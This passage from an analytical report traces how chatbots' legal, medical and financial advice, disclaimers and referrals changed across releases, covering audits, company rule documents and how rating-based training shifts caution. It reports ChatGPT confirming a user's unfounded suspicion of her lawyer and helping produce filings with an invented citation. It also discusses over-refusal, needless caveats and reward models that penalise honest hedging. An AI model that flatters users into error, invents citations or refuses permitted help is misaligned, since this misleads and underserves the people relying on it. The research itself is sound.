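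The rise in advice is harder to interpret for any one product because the trend mixes release date with size and developer. The nine models dated before 2025 all have openly published weights, and seven of them have 13 billion parameters or fewer. The six commercial models all date from October 2025 or later. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the nine and gave the least advice of all. The developer may matter more, because Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1 are at opposite ends of the range but less than four months apart by the study's dates.

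Escher and colleagues used only open models for the early years because these remain available unchanged, so the audit can't show how ChatGPT's legal answers changed after 2023. The paper does quote three OpenAI models on whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning. GPT-3.5 Turbo began with "I am not a lawyer" and offered general information, while GPT-5.5 assumed the user was in California and gave a view of the case. These replies fit the trend, but they answer only one question and came from different sources.

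The paper's only comparison of two named models from one developer is between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often overall, and its rate was higher in 60 of the 65 cases. In January 2026, between the two releases, Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice, and Escher and colleagues treat the result as evidence that policy has an effect. But the models also differed in tier, since Haiku 4.5 was the default for free users and Fable 5 was the top model for paying users. Comparing an older and a newer model of the same tier would be a much better test.

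Including the user's state raised the rate of advice for 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 points. Escher and colleagues suggest that personal details make models more willing to advise. Another explanation may be that models given the state can name the right form, which the grading rules count as advice. If so, including the state makes an answer both more useful to the tenant or debtor and more likely to break the law.

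Referrals also fell by a median of 12.6 points from the first reply to the second, then stayed about level. This may be because a model that has just recommended a lawyer doesn't repeat the advice, or because the later requests were different tasks. Recording whether each conversation contains a referral, as well as whether each reply does, would help separate these explanations.

The audit doesn't provide a refusal rate either, because its "no advice" label covers both general information and bare refusals, such as gpt-oss-20b's "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The judge model agreed moderately with two human labellers on what counted as advice, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.59, compared with 0.78 between the labellers themselves. Escher and colleagues report no such check for referrals. The model with the fewest referrals, chat-latest, appears from its name to be an alias rather than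 a snapshot.

Four attorneys then read ten conversations each. They found that the chatbots asked too few of the follow-up questions experts had hoped for in 2023, and that some of the questions they did ask were too intrusive. The personal injury lawyers found that chatbots failed to ask crash victims about neurological injuries, which lay people tend to overlook. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested measures such as bankruptcy without asking whether a delay would help the owner. The immigration lawyer objected that chat-latest asked about visa violations and arrests to fill in a form, with no guarantee that the answers would stay confidential.

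The attorneys liked the encouragement to seek help and the lists of resources, but feared that a ready-made document would discourage people from seeing a lawyer. They did not compare the replies with those of human lawyers, or with what happens to people who get no help. Lawyers also have a commercial interest in the rules against unlicensed practice, and Escher and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers start more complaints under them than consumers do.

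### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over legal help that ChatGPT had given Graciela Dela Torre. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the company's allegations. Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she asked her attorney about reopening the case, and he told her that the release prevented it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been gaslighting her, and ChatGPT told her that he had. She dismissed her attorneys and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation.

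Nippon Life wants $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement, and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is a tool rather than a person, and that ChatGPT lacks the knowledge and intent the other claims require. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model.

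The case was still pending in October 2026. As Kalish points out, Illinois has had a law since 1917 that bans corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon Life relied on an older statute, originally meant for unlicensed individuals. If the judge finds that the older statute doesn't cover chatbots, the ruling won't settle whether the 1917 law does.

It is also unclear how much a disclaimer would help a company in OpenAI's position. *Designed to Cross* argues that whether a system is practising law depends on how it is built, not on its disclaimers. But in 1999 the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a disclaimer, after a court found that a program for writing wills amounted to practising law.

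The case gives one side's account of one user's conversations with ChatGPT, and it doesn't show a change between model releases. It does illustrate the limits of a referral. Dela Torre already had a lawyer, whose advice was apparently correct, so the standard suggestion to consult one would have made little difference. She needed ChatGPT to explain what a signed release means and to question her suspicion instead of confirming it.

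### Advice about money

Several studies of financial advice include successive models, but they measure the advice itself. *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?* (2024) scored three versions of ChatGPT by topic. On investing and financial planning, the score rose from about 41 for ChatGPT 3.5 to 72 for ChatGPT 4, and was 70 for ChatGPT 4o. On loans and debt, the three versions scored 60, 70 and 70. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) gave the same survey prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra and worked out how much people would save, spend and hold in shares if they followed the advice. These methods could show that a new release steers people towards riskier investments, which counting refusals, disclaimers, hedges and referrals would not show.

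A model can give cautious financial advice without using cautious wording. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most models in one study recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The researchers estimated that this could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility. However, fees cancelled much of the human advisers' advantage.

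A portfolio can also match what the user asked for and still be wrong for them. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that the models' recommendations depended mostly on how users rated their own tolerance for risk. Human advisers also have to consider whether the client can afford a loss. Someone with few savings who calls themselves adventurous could therefore get dangerous advice from a model. Letting the models search the web reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses people's repeated answers to questions about risk to test how stable the advice is, and recommends that companies monitor the problem by running the same kind of audit on their returning clients.

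Financial referrals can also be useless. When Which? asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT referred it to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. A judge model would count that as a referral unless it had been instructed to check that the service still existed.

### Assistants with access to bank accounts

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the United States connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reported that the service covers more than 12,000 institutions and can read balances, transactions, investments and debts but can't move money. *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers* (Hall, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended the service to American Plus subscribers on 30 June. Anthropic had a rival product by November, and *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compared the two products'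 privacy settings.

With a connected account, an assistant can give a tailored answer to even a vague question, such as "Am I saving enough?", without having to ask about the user's income and debts. This could correct the weakness that *One Size Fits None* describes, since the account data can show whether the user can afford a loss. It could also lead people to trust a recommendation more than they should.

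No public test appears to compare ChatGPT's or Claude's financial answers with and without a connected account. Such a test would need invented accounts with the same balances for each release, because different balances might themselves change the advice. The tester would also have to save the sign-up screens and dashboards, in case they contain disclaimers.

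## What the companies' written rules asked for

OpenAI has had a public rule on legal, medical and financial advice since May 2024. The wording it adopted in February 2025 let a model recommend a professional without also writing a disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor". Anthropic's position changed more. In 2023 it wanted its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, but by January 2026 it wanted them to give frank advice tailored to the person. Google and xAI have published much less about what they intend.

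### OpenAI's clause on regulated advice

OpenAI's original rule, under the heading "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping", was that the assistant should give people information on these topics "without providing regulated advice" (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). OpenAI rewrote the clause in February 2025 and kept the new wording in October.

| Version | Advice to avoid | Disclaimers and referrals |
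|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "regulated advice" | Any disclaimer should be concise, explain that the assistant can't give the regulated advice requested, and recommend a professional as appropriate |
| February 2025 | "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional" | The assistant should include a concise disclaimer stating that it is not a professional "and/or" recommending licensed help when appropriate |
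| October 2025 | Same as February | Same as February |

The legal definition of regulated advice varies from place to place. Whether advice is definitive depends mostly on how firmly the assistant gives it. A model can avoid giving definitive advice by hedging, for example by writing that dizziness on standing is "typically" caused by orthostatic hypotension.

In 2024 OpenAI described what a disclaimer should contain if the assistant gave one. From February 2025 the rule was stricter, because the assistant was supposed to include a disclaimer every time, but also looser, because it could either say that it was not a professional or recommend someone who was. OpenAI calls both of these disclaimers, but in this report the second is a referral. A reply that ends "see a doctor if this keeps happening" therefore follows OpenAI's rule, and a researcher who searched only for "I'm not a doctor" would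 wrongly count it as a violation.

OpenAI may never have strictly required both of the things its 2024 rule joined with "and". Its approved answer to the dizziness question hasn't changed since that first version. The answer recommends seeing a doctor under certain conditions but doesn't say that the assistant can't give medical advice.

In the stock example, OpenAI expected the assistant to give the user useful information even though it couldn't give direct financial advice. When a user asks whether to buy shares in Acme, the approved reply begins "I can't give direct financial advice", which sounds like the start of a refusal. It then recommends broad index funds over individual stocks for most people, suggests a licensed professional, and offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against Acme. The reply that OpenAI rejects states the same limit and also mentions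 the user's goals, timeline and tolerance for risk, but only as reasons why it can't answer.

OpenAI applied the same idea outside the licensed professions. In another example from February 2025, a user shows the assistant how they are holding a kitchen knife. OpenAI approves a reply that begins "I am not an expert in handling knives", points out that the grip looks loose and suggests a video. It rejects a reply that only recommends professional guidance, commenting "Refuses to be helpful", and so treats a referral alone as a kind of refusal.

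OpenAI gave the clause on regulated advice developer-level authority, so a business using the API can explicitly override it but a user normally can't. For example, a hospital could switch off the referrals in a tool for its own doctors, but on paper a ChatGPT user can't do the same by telling it to stop suggesting doctors. Users can override the neighbouring section on mental health. A patient can therefore waive the instruction not to recommend specific treatments for depression, but not the instruction to avoid definitive medical advice. Where the two sections overlap, OpenAI's ordering of authority levels suggests that the clause on regulated advice should take precedence.

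OpenAI also published a version in April 2025. The clause is identical in the February and October texts, so if the April version changed it, OpenAI later reversed the change. In another passage of the April version, OpenAI told its models to obey instructions except in categories that called for "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI had replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion" and added a commitment that people using ChatGPT should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Refusing to tell someone the signs of a stroke would break that commitment, even with a disclaimer.

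Readers who rely on announcements can miss changes this small. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published with the February 2025 version, that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. But it puts dated versions in a public repository, so anyone can compare them word by word.

### Whether the missing disclaimers broke the rule

Disclaimers were disappearing before OpenAI made them optional. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o no longer added any to its answers about mammograms. OpenAI published the "and/or" wording about three months later. An internal draft might have contained that wording earlier, but the order of events suggests that OpenAI changed its rules to match what its models already did, or at least that the published change did not cause the decline in disclaimers.

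The 2025 wording doesn't require the sentence "I'm not a doctor", so a reply that omits it breaks this part of the clause only if it also omits an appropriate referral. Sharma and colleagues did not count referrals, so their zeros don't show whether OpenAI's models followed the rule.

The audit of 41 models is more informative because it recorded both disclaimers and referrals. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave patients a disclaimer but nearly always gave a referral. Since the clause calls for a disclaimer "and/or" a referral, this is close to complete compliance, even if the judge model overcounted referrals. Clinicians received fewer referrals, but the clause calls for one only when appropriate, and a psychiatrist is already a licensed professional.

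A breach is easier to argue on legal questions, where OpenAI's chat-latest recommended a lawyer or legal aid less often than any other model in Escher and colleagues' audit. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the audit didn't count disclaimers, and a model that recommends a lawyer in its first reply has arguably satisfied the clause for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the clause applies to each reply or to the conversation as a whole.

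The ban on definitive advice may matter more than the choice between a disclaimer and a referral. GPT-5.5, for instance, gave a view of the user's own case when asked about shouting "I resign" at a manager. Adding "you may wish to consult a lawyer" would satisfy the second sentence of the clause, but the answer could still breach the first, which bans definitive advice. Studies that count only disclaimers and referrals would miss such a breach.

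For teenagers, OpenAI asked for something closer to the old disclaimer. According to its notes on the December 2025 update, a model that detects a credible risk should also tell a user aged 13 to 17 plainly that it is no substitute for care from people. A model that had stopped giving such disclaimers to adults would have needed to start again for teenagers. The audit had no prompts from identified teenagers, so it can't show whether this happened.

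### The 2026 revisions of the Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 and again, much more thoroughly, on 29 October. Its release notes for these updates don't mention the clause on regulated advice, so it is unclear whether OpenAI kept it.

In August, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The title could refer to disclaimers such as "I'm not a lawyer" or to admitting that the assistant can't open a file, but the notes include no explanation. According to the notes, OpenAI also removed guidance meant for older models that did not reason before answering, and clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks how to reopen a settlement after signing away the right to do so may need that premise corrected more than a referral.

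The October version has a new structure. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company therefore grouped its guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, and four bear directly on advice:

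| Value | What OpenAI means by it | Possible effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation | Respecting firm limits and considering foreseeable consequences | Referrals in dangerous situations |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about | Hedges where the model is unsure |
| Human agency | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act | Fuller information, fewer refusals |
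| Care | Considering people's circumstances and following social and professional norms | Referrals where a good professional would make one |

The last column is an interpretation. OpenAI's fifth value, faithfulness to human intent, underlies the others and could support more or less caution, depending on what the user wants.

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices, includes OpenAI's statement that the October revision "adjusts some behavioral defaults". The clause on regulated advice was a default, so those adjustments could have included changing or removing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. That is mild evidence against a large change, but the comparison concentrated on what looked new and important, so it would probably have left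 out a single changed conjunction. Tests of a model trained after October 2026 should take the wording from the dated text, because the 2025 clause may no longer apply.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style and expects style to adapt to what people prefer. If "I'm not a doctor" counts as style, a model should drop it after learning that users find it annoying, but their annoyance isn't a sufficient reason to drop a safeguard. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI kept stronger defaults for some behaviour, such as approaching questions objectively, which the model should not abandon merely because it guesses what users want to hear. A referral that a user would rather not read seems closer to objectivity than to a style choice such as paragraph length.

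The new text is also clearer about paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but leave the decision to them. If someone has refused to see a doctor, this guidance would favour explaining once what could go wrong over repeating the referral in every reply.

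Some warnings have moved from the conversation to notices for software developers. In November 2026 OpenAI gave API customers versions of its models for healthcare, which can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. OpenAI told those customers, in a notice that Releasebot reproduces, that the configurations "do not replace professional medical judgment". Patients see a similar warning only if the app they use shows one.

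### Usage policies and the October 2025 rumour

In early November 2025, people on social media claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give legal or health advice. They were referring to a revision of OpenAI's usage policies dated 29 October, which prohibits using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health work, replied that the claim was untrue, that this part of the terms was not new, and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

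Earlier copies of the policies largely support him. In March 2023, OpenAI already prohibited telling people that they had or did not have a particular health condition, and offering tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. In January 2024, it told businesses building on its API not to provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the business disclosed that it was using AI.

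The wording did change in October 2025, though, when OpenAI merged separate lists of rules into one that covered all its products. A restriction it had addressed to businesses now appeared in a policy for everybody. OpenAI also removed the example of financial advice and the requirement to disclose the use of AI from the sentence stating that restriction. A person who read only the new policy could reasonably have thought that OpenAI had introduced a ban.

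The larger mistake was to treat OpenAI's usage policies as rules for the model. OpenAI explains that these policies set out how people should use ChatGPT and the API, while the Model Spec describes how the model should behave. The usage policies are part of the company's agreement with its customers, and OpenAI can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Publishing a new policy doesn't retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.

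Either rule can be broken without breaking the other. A company that sells ChatGPT's answers as the work of a divorce lawyer, with no lawyer involved, breaks the usage policy even if every answer is careful and recommends seeing a lawyer. If ChatGPT tells a user "You have orthostatic hypotension", the model has departed from the Model Spec, but the user has not broken the usage policy.

Some reports that corrected the rumour repeated the confusion. Particle.news' *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Rules*, for example, said the update barred ChatGPT from giving advice that substitutes for licensed professionals, although it also noted that ChatGPT would still provide general information.

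The dates also support OpenAI's denial. On 27 October, two days before the policy revision, OpenAI had published the version of the Model Spec in which it still told its models to give people information on legal, medical and financial questions. This is good evidence of what the company intended but weaker evidence that replies stayed the same, which only saved answers from the weeks before and after could establish. The audits of 2026 found OpenAI's newer models discussing treatments and legal problems in detail, so the predicted ban did not happen.

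A usage policy can still affect replies if the company builds a system to enforce it. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of its product that the Model Spec doesn't describe. If a filter enforced a rule for users by blocking requests for legal documents, users would see refusals, so a tester should check for a filter before attributing such refusals to training.

Anthropic's terms contain a similar rule that is stricter in one respect. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, which tracks the terms as updated in March 2026, quotes a restriction on relying on the service to buy or sell securities, or "to provide or receive advice about securities". Read literally, this covers a private person who asks Claude whether to sell some shares. Claude may well answer, because the restriction binds the customer and not the model. ConductAtlas concludes that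 a user who loses money on a flawed answer has no recourse against Anthropic, but a court might not enforce the term that broadly.

### Anthropic's two constitutions

Anthropic calls its main statement of intended behaviour a constitution. The version it published in May 2023 listed principles from several sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and DeepMind's rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow. In training, a model chose whichever of two answers better fitted a principle.

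Two of the principles taken from Sparrow's rules concerned professional advice. Under the first, the model was to prefer the answer that gave the least impression of medical authority and offered no medical advice. Under the second, it was to prefer the answer that least seemed to give specific legal advice, and to suggest asking a lawyer instead. The model could still discuss general questions about medicine and law.

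Because these principles compared answers, they set no point at which an answer was cautious enough. Given two modest replies about a rash, they favored the one that sounded less like a doctor, even if the other was more useful and equally safe. Anthropic included other principles with the opposite effect, such as one against sounding condescending, so the list did not simply reward the most timid answer. But OpenAI's clause of May 2024, which called for information and a short disclaimer, was already more permissive than the two principles on medicine and law.

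Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long document that explains its reasons. The new constitution nearly reverses the old one on advice. Anthropic wants Claude to offer frank advice that draws on extensive knowledge, fits the person's situation, and comes from care rather than defensive caution. It considers unhelpful answers to have real downsides. The faults it lists for an over-cautious model include refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and adding needless caveats.

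In 2023 Anthropic wanted its models to give legal information but not legal advice. Its 2026 constitution encourages them to give advice too when this helps the user. This is a much clearer change of norm than OpenAI's "and/or". Escher and colleagues' comparison of Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Fable 5 is consistent with this change, but can't show how much the constitution contributed.

The new constitution keeps some fixed points. Anthropic expects Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include recognising the limits of its expertise. Users can have it stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. A business can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should direct them to emergency services if a life is in danger.

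Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 Model Spec widened the difference. Someone measuring drift can check whether a reply has the disclaimer or referral that OpenAI's 2025 clause requires. Anthropic's standard is harder to apply because it involves deciding whether a caveat was needless, and two lawyers could easily disagree about that.

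Anthropic's system prompts are more specific than the constitution and, on law and money, more cautious. In its November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told the model to avoid confident recommendations on legal and financial questions, give people the facts they needed to decide for themselves, and remind them that it was not a lawyer or financial advisor. The instruction to give that reminder was still in the prompt for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, eight months after Anthropic warned against needless caveats in the constitution.

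The two documents are consistent if one sentence about not being a lawyer counts as a useful caveat. But the prompt requires such a sentence on legal and financial questions generally, even when it adds little, as when a user asks what a notary does. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, a referral would have been enough. Anthropic's app may therefore have had a stricter rule on disclaimers than ChatGPT, even though Anthropic's constitution is bolder.

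Audits through the API can't test the effect of these prompts, because they apply only to Anthropic's own apps. The 41-model audit found low disclaimer rates for Claude, but it tested the models without the prompt. Those rates are also for mental health questions, where the app prompt asks Claude to suggest seeing a doctor or therapist, not to state its qualifications. A fair test would ask the same Claude model legal and financial questions with and without the published prompt.

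### Google, xAI and Microsoft

More developers now publish rules of this kind. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft released its own in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them. The paper proposes guidance, with a taxonomy of what a specification can contain.

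Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app mostly list outputs to avoid. One entry covers factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. This rule concerns accuracy, so a model can follow it without giving any disclaimer or referral. In its separate terms for generative AI, Google has told users not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. That rule, like OpenAI's usage policy, applies to users.

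xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them had made Grok raise a political subject in unrelated conversations. Its acceptable use policy asks users to obey the law and not to harm people. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published a rule on when a model should disclaim expertise or recommend a professional.

This limits what outsiders can conclude from how Google's and xAI's models behave. Disclaimers almost disappeared between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash in Sharma and colleagues' test on health questions, and became less common over three Grok releases in the 41-model audit. The size of these changes is public, but what the companies intended is not. With OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders can at least compare such a fall with what the company had written at the time.

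## How training on ratings and rubrics changes caution

Training on people's ratings could have caused the decline in disclaimers from OpenAI's models without anyone intending it. The company's published rules probably didn't cause it. Other parts of training make models more cautious, or replace one kind of caution with another.

### How a slight preference becomes a large change

Suppose people compare pairs of answers to health questions. The answers in each pair are identical except that one includes "I'm not a doctor". People pick the answer without the disclaimer 55% of the time. The assistant starts out giving a disclaimer in 26% of its answers, about GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate in Sharma and colleagues' test. The other numbers in this example are invented.

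The developer first turns people's choices into rewards. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B to the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time. A 55% preference for the answer without the disclaimer implies that its reward is higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20.

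Next, the developer trains the assistant to earn higher rewards. Training on reward alone can push a model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is then:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. Beta (β) sets the size of the penalty. The optimum has a simple form:

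new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two kinds of answer it cancels out, which leaves a rule for the odds:

new odds of a disclaimer = starting odds × e^(−gap ÷ β)

A rate of 26% means odds of 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or 0.351. If beta is 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e^−2, or 0.135. The new odds are 0.048, and disclaimers fall to 4.5% of answers. If beta is 0.05, the multiplier is e^−4 and they fall to 0.6%. The same taste in the other direction would make disclaimers much more common:

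| Beta | Disclaimers if 55% prefer the answer without one | Disclaimers if 55% prefer the answer with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 95% |

The change is so large because training pushes the model toward the answer with the higher reward, limited only by the penalty, rather than toward the raters' 55–45 split. With a beta of 1, training multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by 45/55, the raters' own odds. With a beta of 0.1, it multiplies them by 45/55 to the tenth power.

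The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that no other reward favours or discourages disclaimers, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, so the change would be smaller. Beta also means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trained a model on health conversations without it. In this example, the optimum without a penalty is to give no disclaimers at all, however slight the preference, but the actual result depends on when training stops.

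The least realistic assumption is that people feel the same about disclaimers on every question. Suppose instead that three quarters of the questions are minor and a quarter are serious, and that 60% of choices go against the disclaimer on minor questions but 60% favour it on serious ones. The overall figure is still 55% against. With a beta of 0.1, training on a reward model that scores disclaimers the same way on both kinds of question will reduce them to 4.5% on each. If the reward model scores them separately, training will reduce disclaimers to 0.6% on minor questions and raise them to 95% on serious ones. The overall rate would then be 24%, barely below where it started, despite large changes on both kinds of question.

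### Doubt in ratings and reward models

Early evidence suggests that real preferences were about as slight as the invented one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four sets of compared texts used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Texts that expressed doubt won 9% less often than plain ones, a split of about 52–48 if the 9% is a relative difference or 55–45 if it is in percentage points.

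The reward model had a far stronger bias than the data it was trained on. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and doubtful ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful statements would mean people choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The test may have exaggerated the gap, because it scored fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. Still, a reward model can evidently magnify a slight preference in its data before anyone uses it to train an assistant.

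Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues examined. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others direct. All five reward models favoured a direct wrong answer over a doubtful wrong one. When the correct answer expressed doubt, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

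Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining by finding a direction in each reward model's internal activations that corresponded to hedging and removing it. Afterwards, the reward models favoured direct answers on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and answers that expressed doubt where they had ranked them incorrectly, so they already contained the information needed to reward hedges sensibly. The test used general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, so we can only infer whether the bias is as strong for answers about a rash or a lease.

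Ratings can favour other hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined GPT-4V's ratings of answers to questions about images. Preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length, and used "appears to" 1.85 times as often. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favour vague statements more than people do. Training could therefore remove "I'm not sure" from the start of an answer while adding "this appears to be" in the middle. A study that used one label for all hedges would record no change, even though most readers would find the new answer more confident.

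Removing hedges can make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedges were a weak warning, since three quarters of the wrong answers had none, but a reward that penalizes every expression of doubt would weaken that warning further.

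### Votes against refusals and disclaimers

Users of the public site Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests with a classifier that separated refusals and disclaimers from ordinary answers. "Ethical" refusals and disclaimers cite harm, law or propriety, while "technical" ones cite the model's own limits.

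| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 4% |

Pasch counts an answer as a disclaimer if it mentions a limit and then attempts the task, so this category also includes some hedges. Ethical disclaimers seem to do well overall, partly because some of the competing answers were outright refusals. But after adjusting for the models, answer length and other features, Pasch found that ethical disclaimers lowered the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points and technical ones by about 10. This is the most direct evidence that people mark down sentences like "I'm not a doctor", although few of the comparisons may have been about health or law.

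The penalty for refusing is much larger. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of their contests, which implies a reward gap of roughly 1.9, over nine times the gap in the invented example. Users also voted against refusals of dangerous requests. Refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. A developer who trained on these votes alone would teach a model to answer almost anything, so training also needs a separate reward for safety.

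Replacing human raters with an AI judge changes how strongly training discourages refusals and disclaimers. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' votes with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on the same contests between answers. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. The AI judges were closer to users on disclaimers. After adjustment, a disclaimer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6 to 9 points with users, 5 to 6 with GPT-4o and 11 to 12 with Llama. A developer who switched from human votes to Llama's could therefore get more refusals and fewer disclaimers without changing the written rules.

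How developers ask for ratings also matters. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 answers each to general questions, including some about health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and some false, and four of the five groups also saw refusals. People rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones but more satisfying than refusals. Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2 on a 1-to-5 scale. Giving a reason raised it to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no clear difference when they were frequent.

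At the end, people rated the assistant as a whole, and the groups that had seen refusals liked it about as much as the group that had not. Ratings of single answers may therefore exaggerate how much refusals damage people's opinion of an assistant. A developer that trains on thumbs-down ratings of single answers would reduce refusals more than one that asks users what they think of the product.

Usage data is similarly mixed. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness of model output as a natural experiment, comparing how often users wrote again after a model refused a prompt and after it answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A moderation tool had given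 every prompt at least a slight risk score, so most were unlike questions about pensions or migraines. Continuing is also a poor measure of satisfaction. In one dataset, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

*WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from people's reactions in real chats. To keep users' complaints from counting against necessary refusals, it has another model label each refusal as justified or false. But its instructions list self-harm among the harmful subjects for which a refusal is correct. By that standard, a flat refusal to a suicidal user would count as justified, although OpenAI has told its models since 2024 not to quit such a conversation. Training on this reward could easily bring such refusals back.

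### Tests that reward guessing

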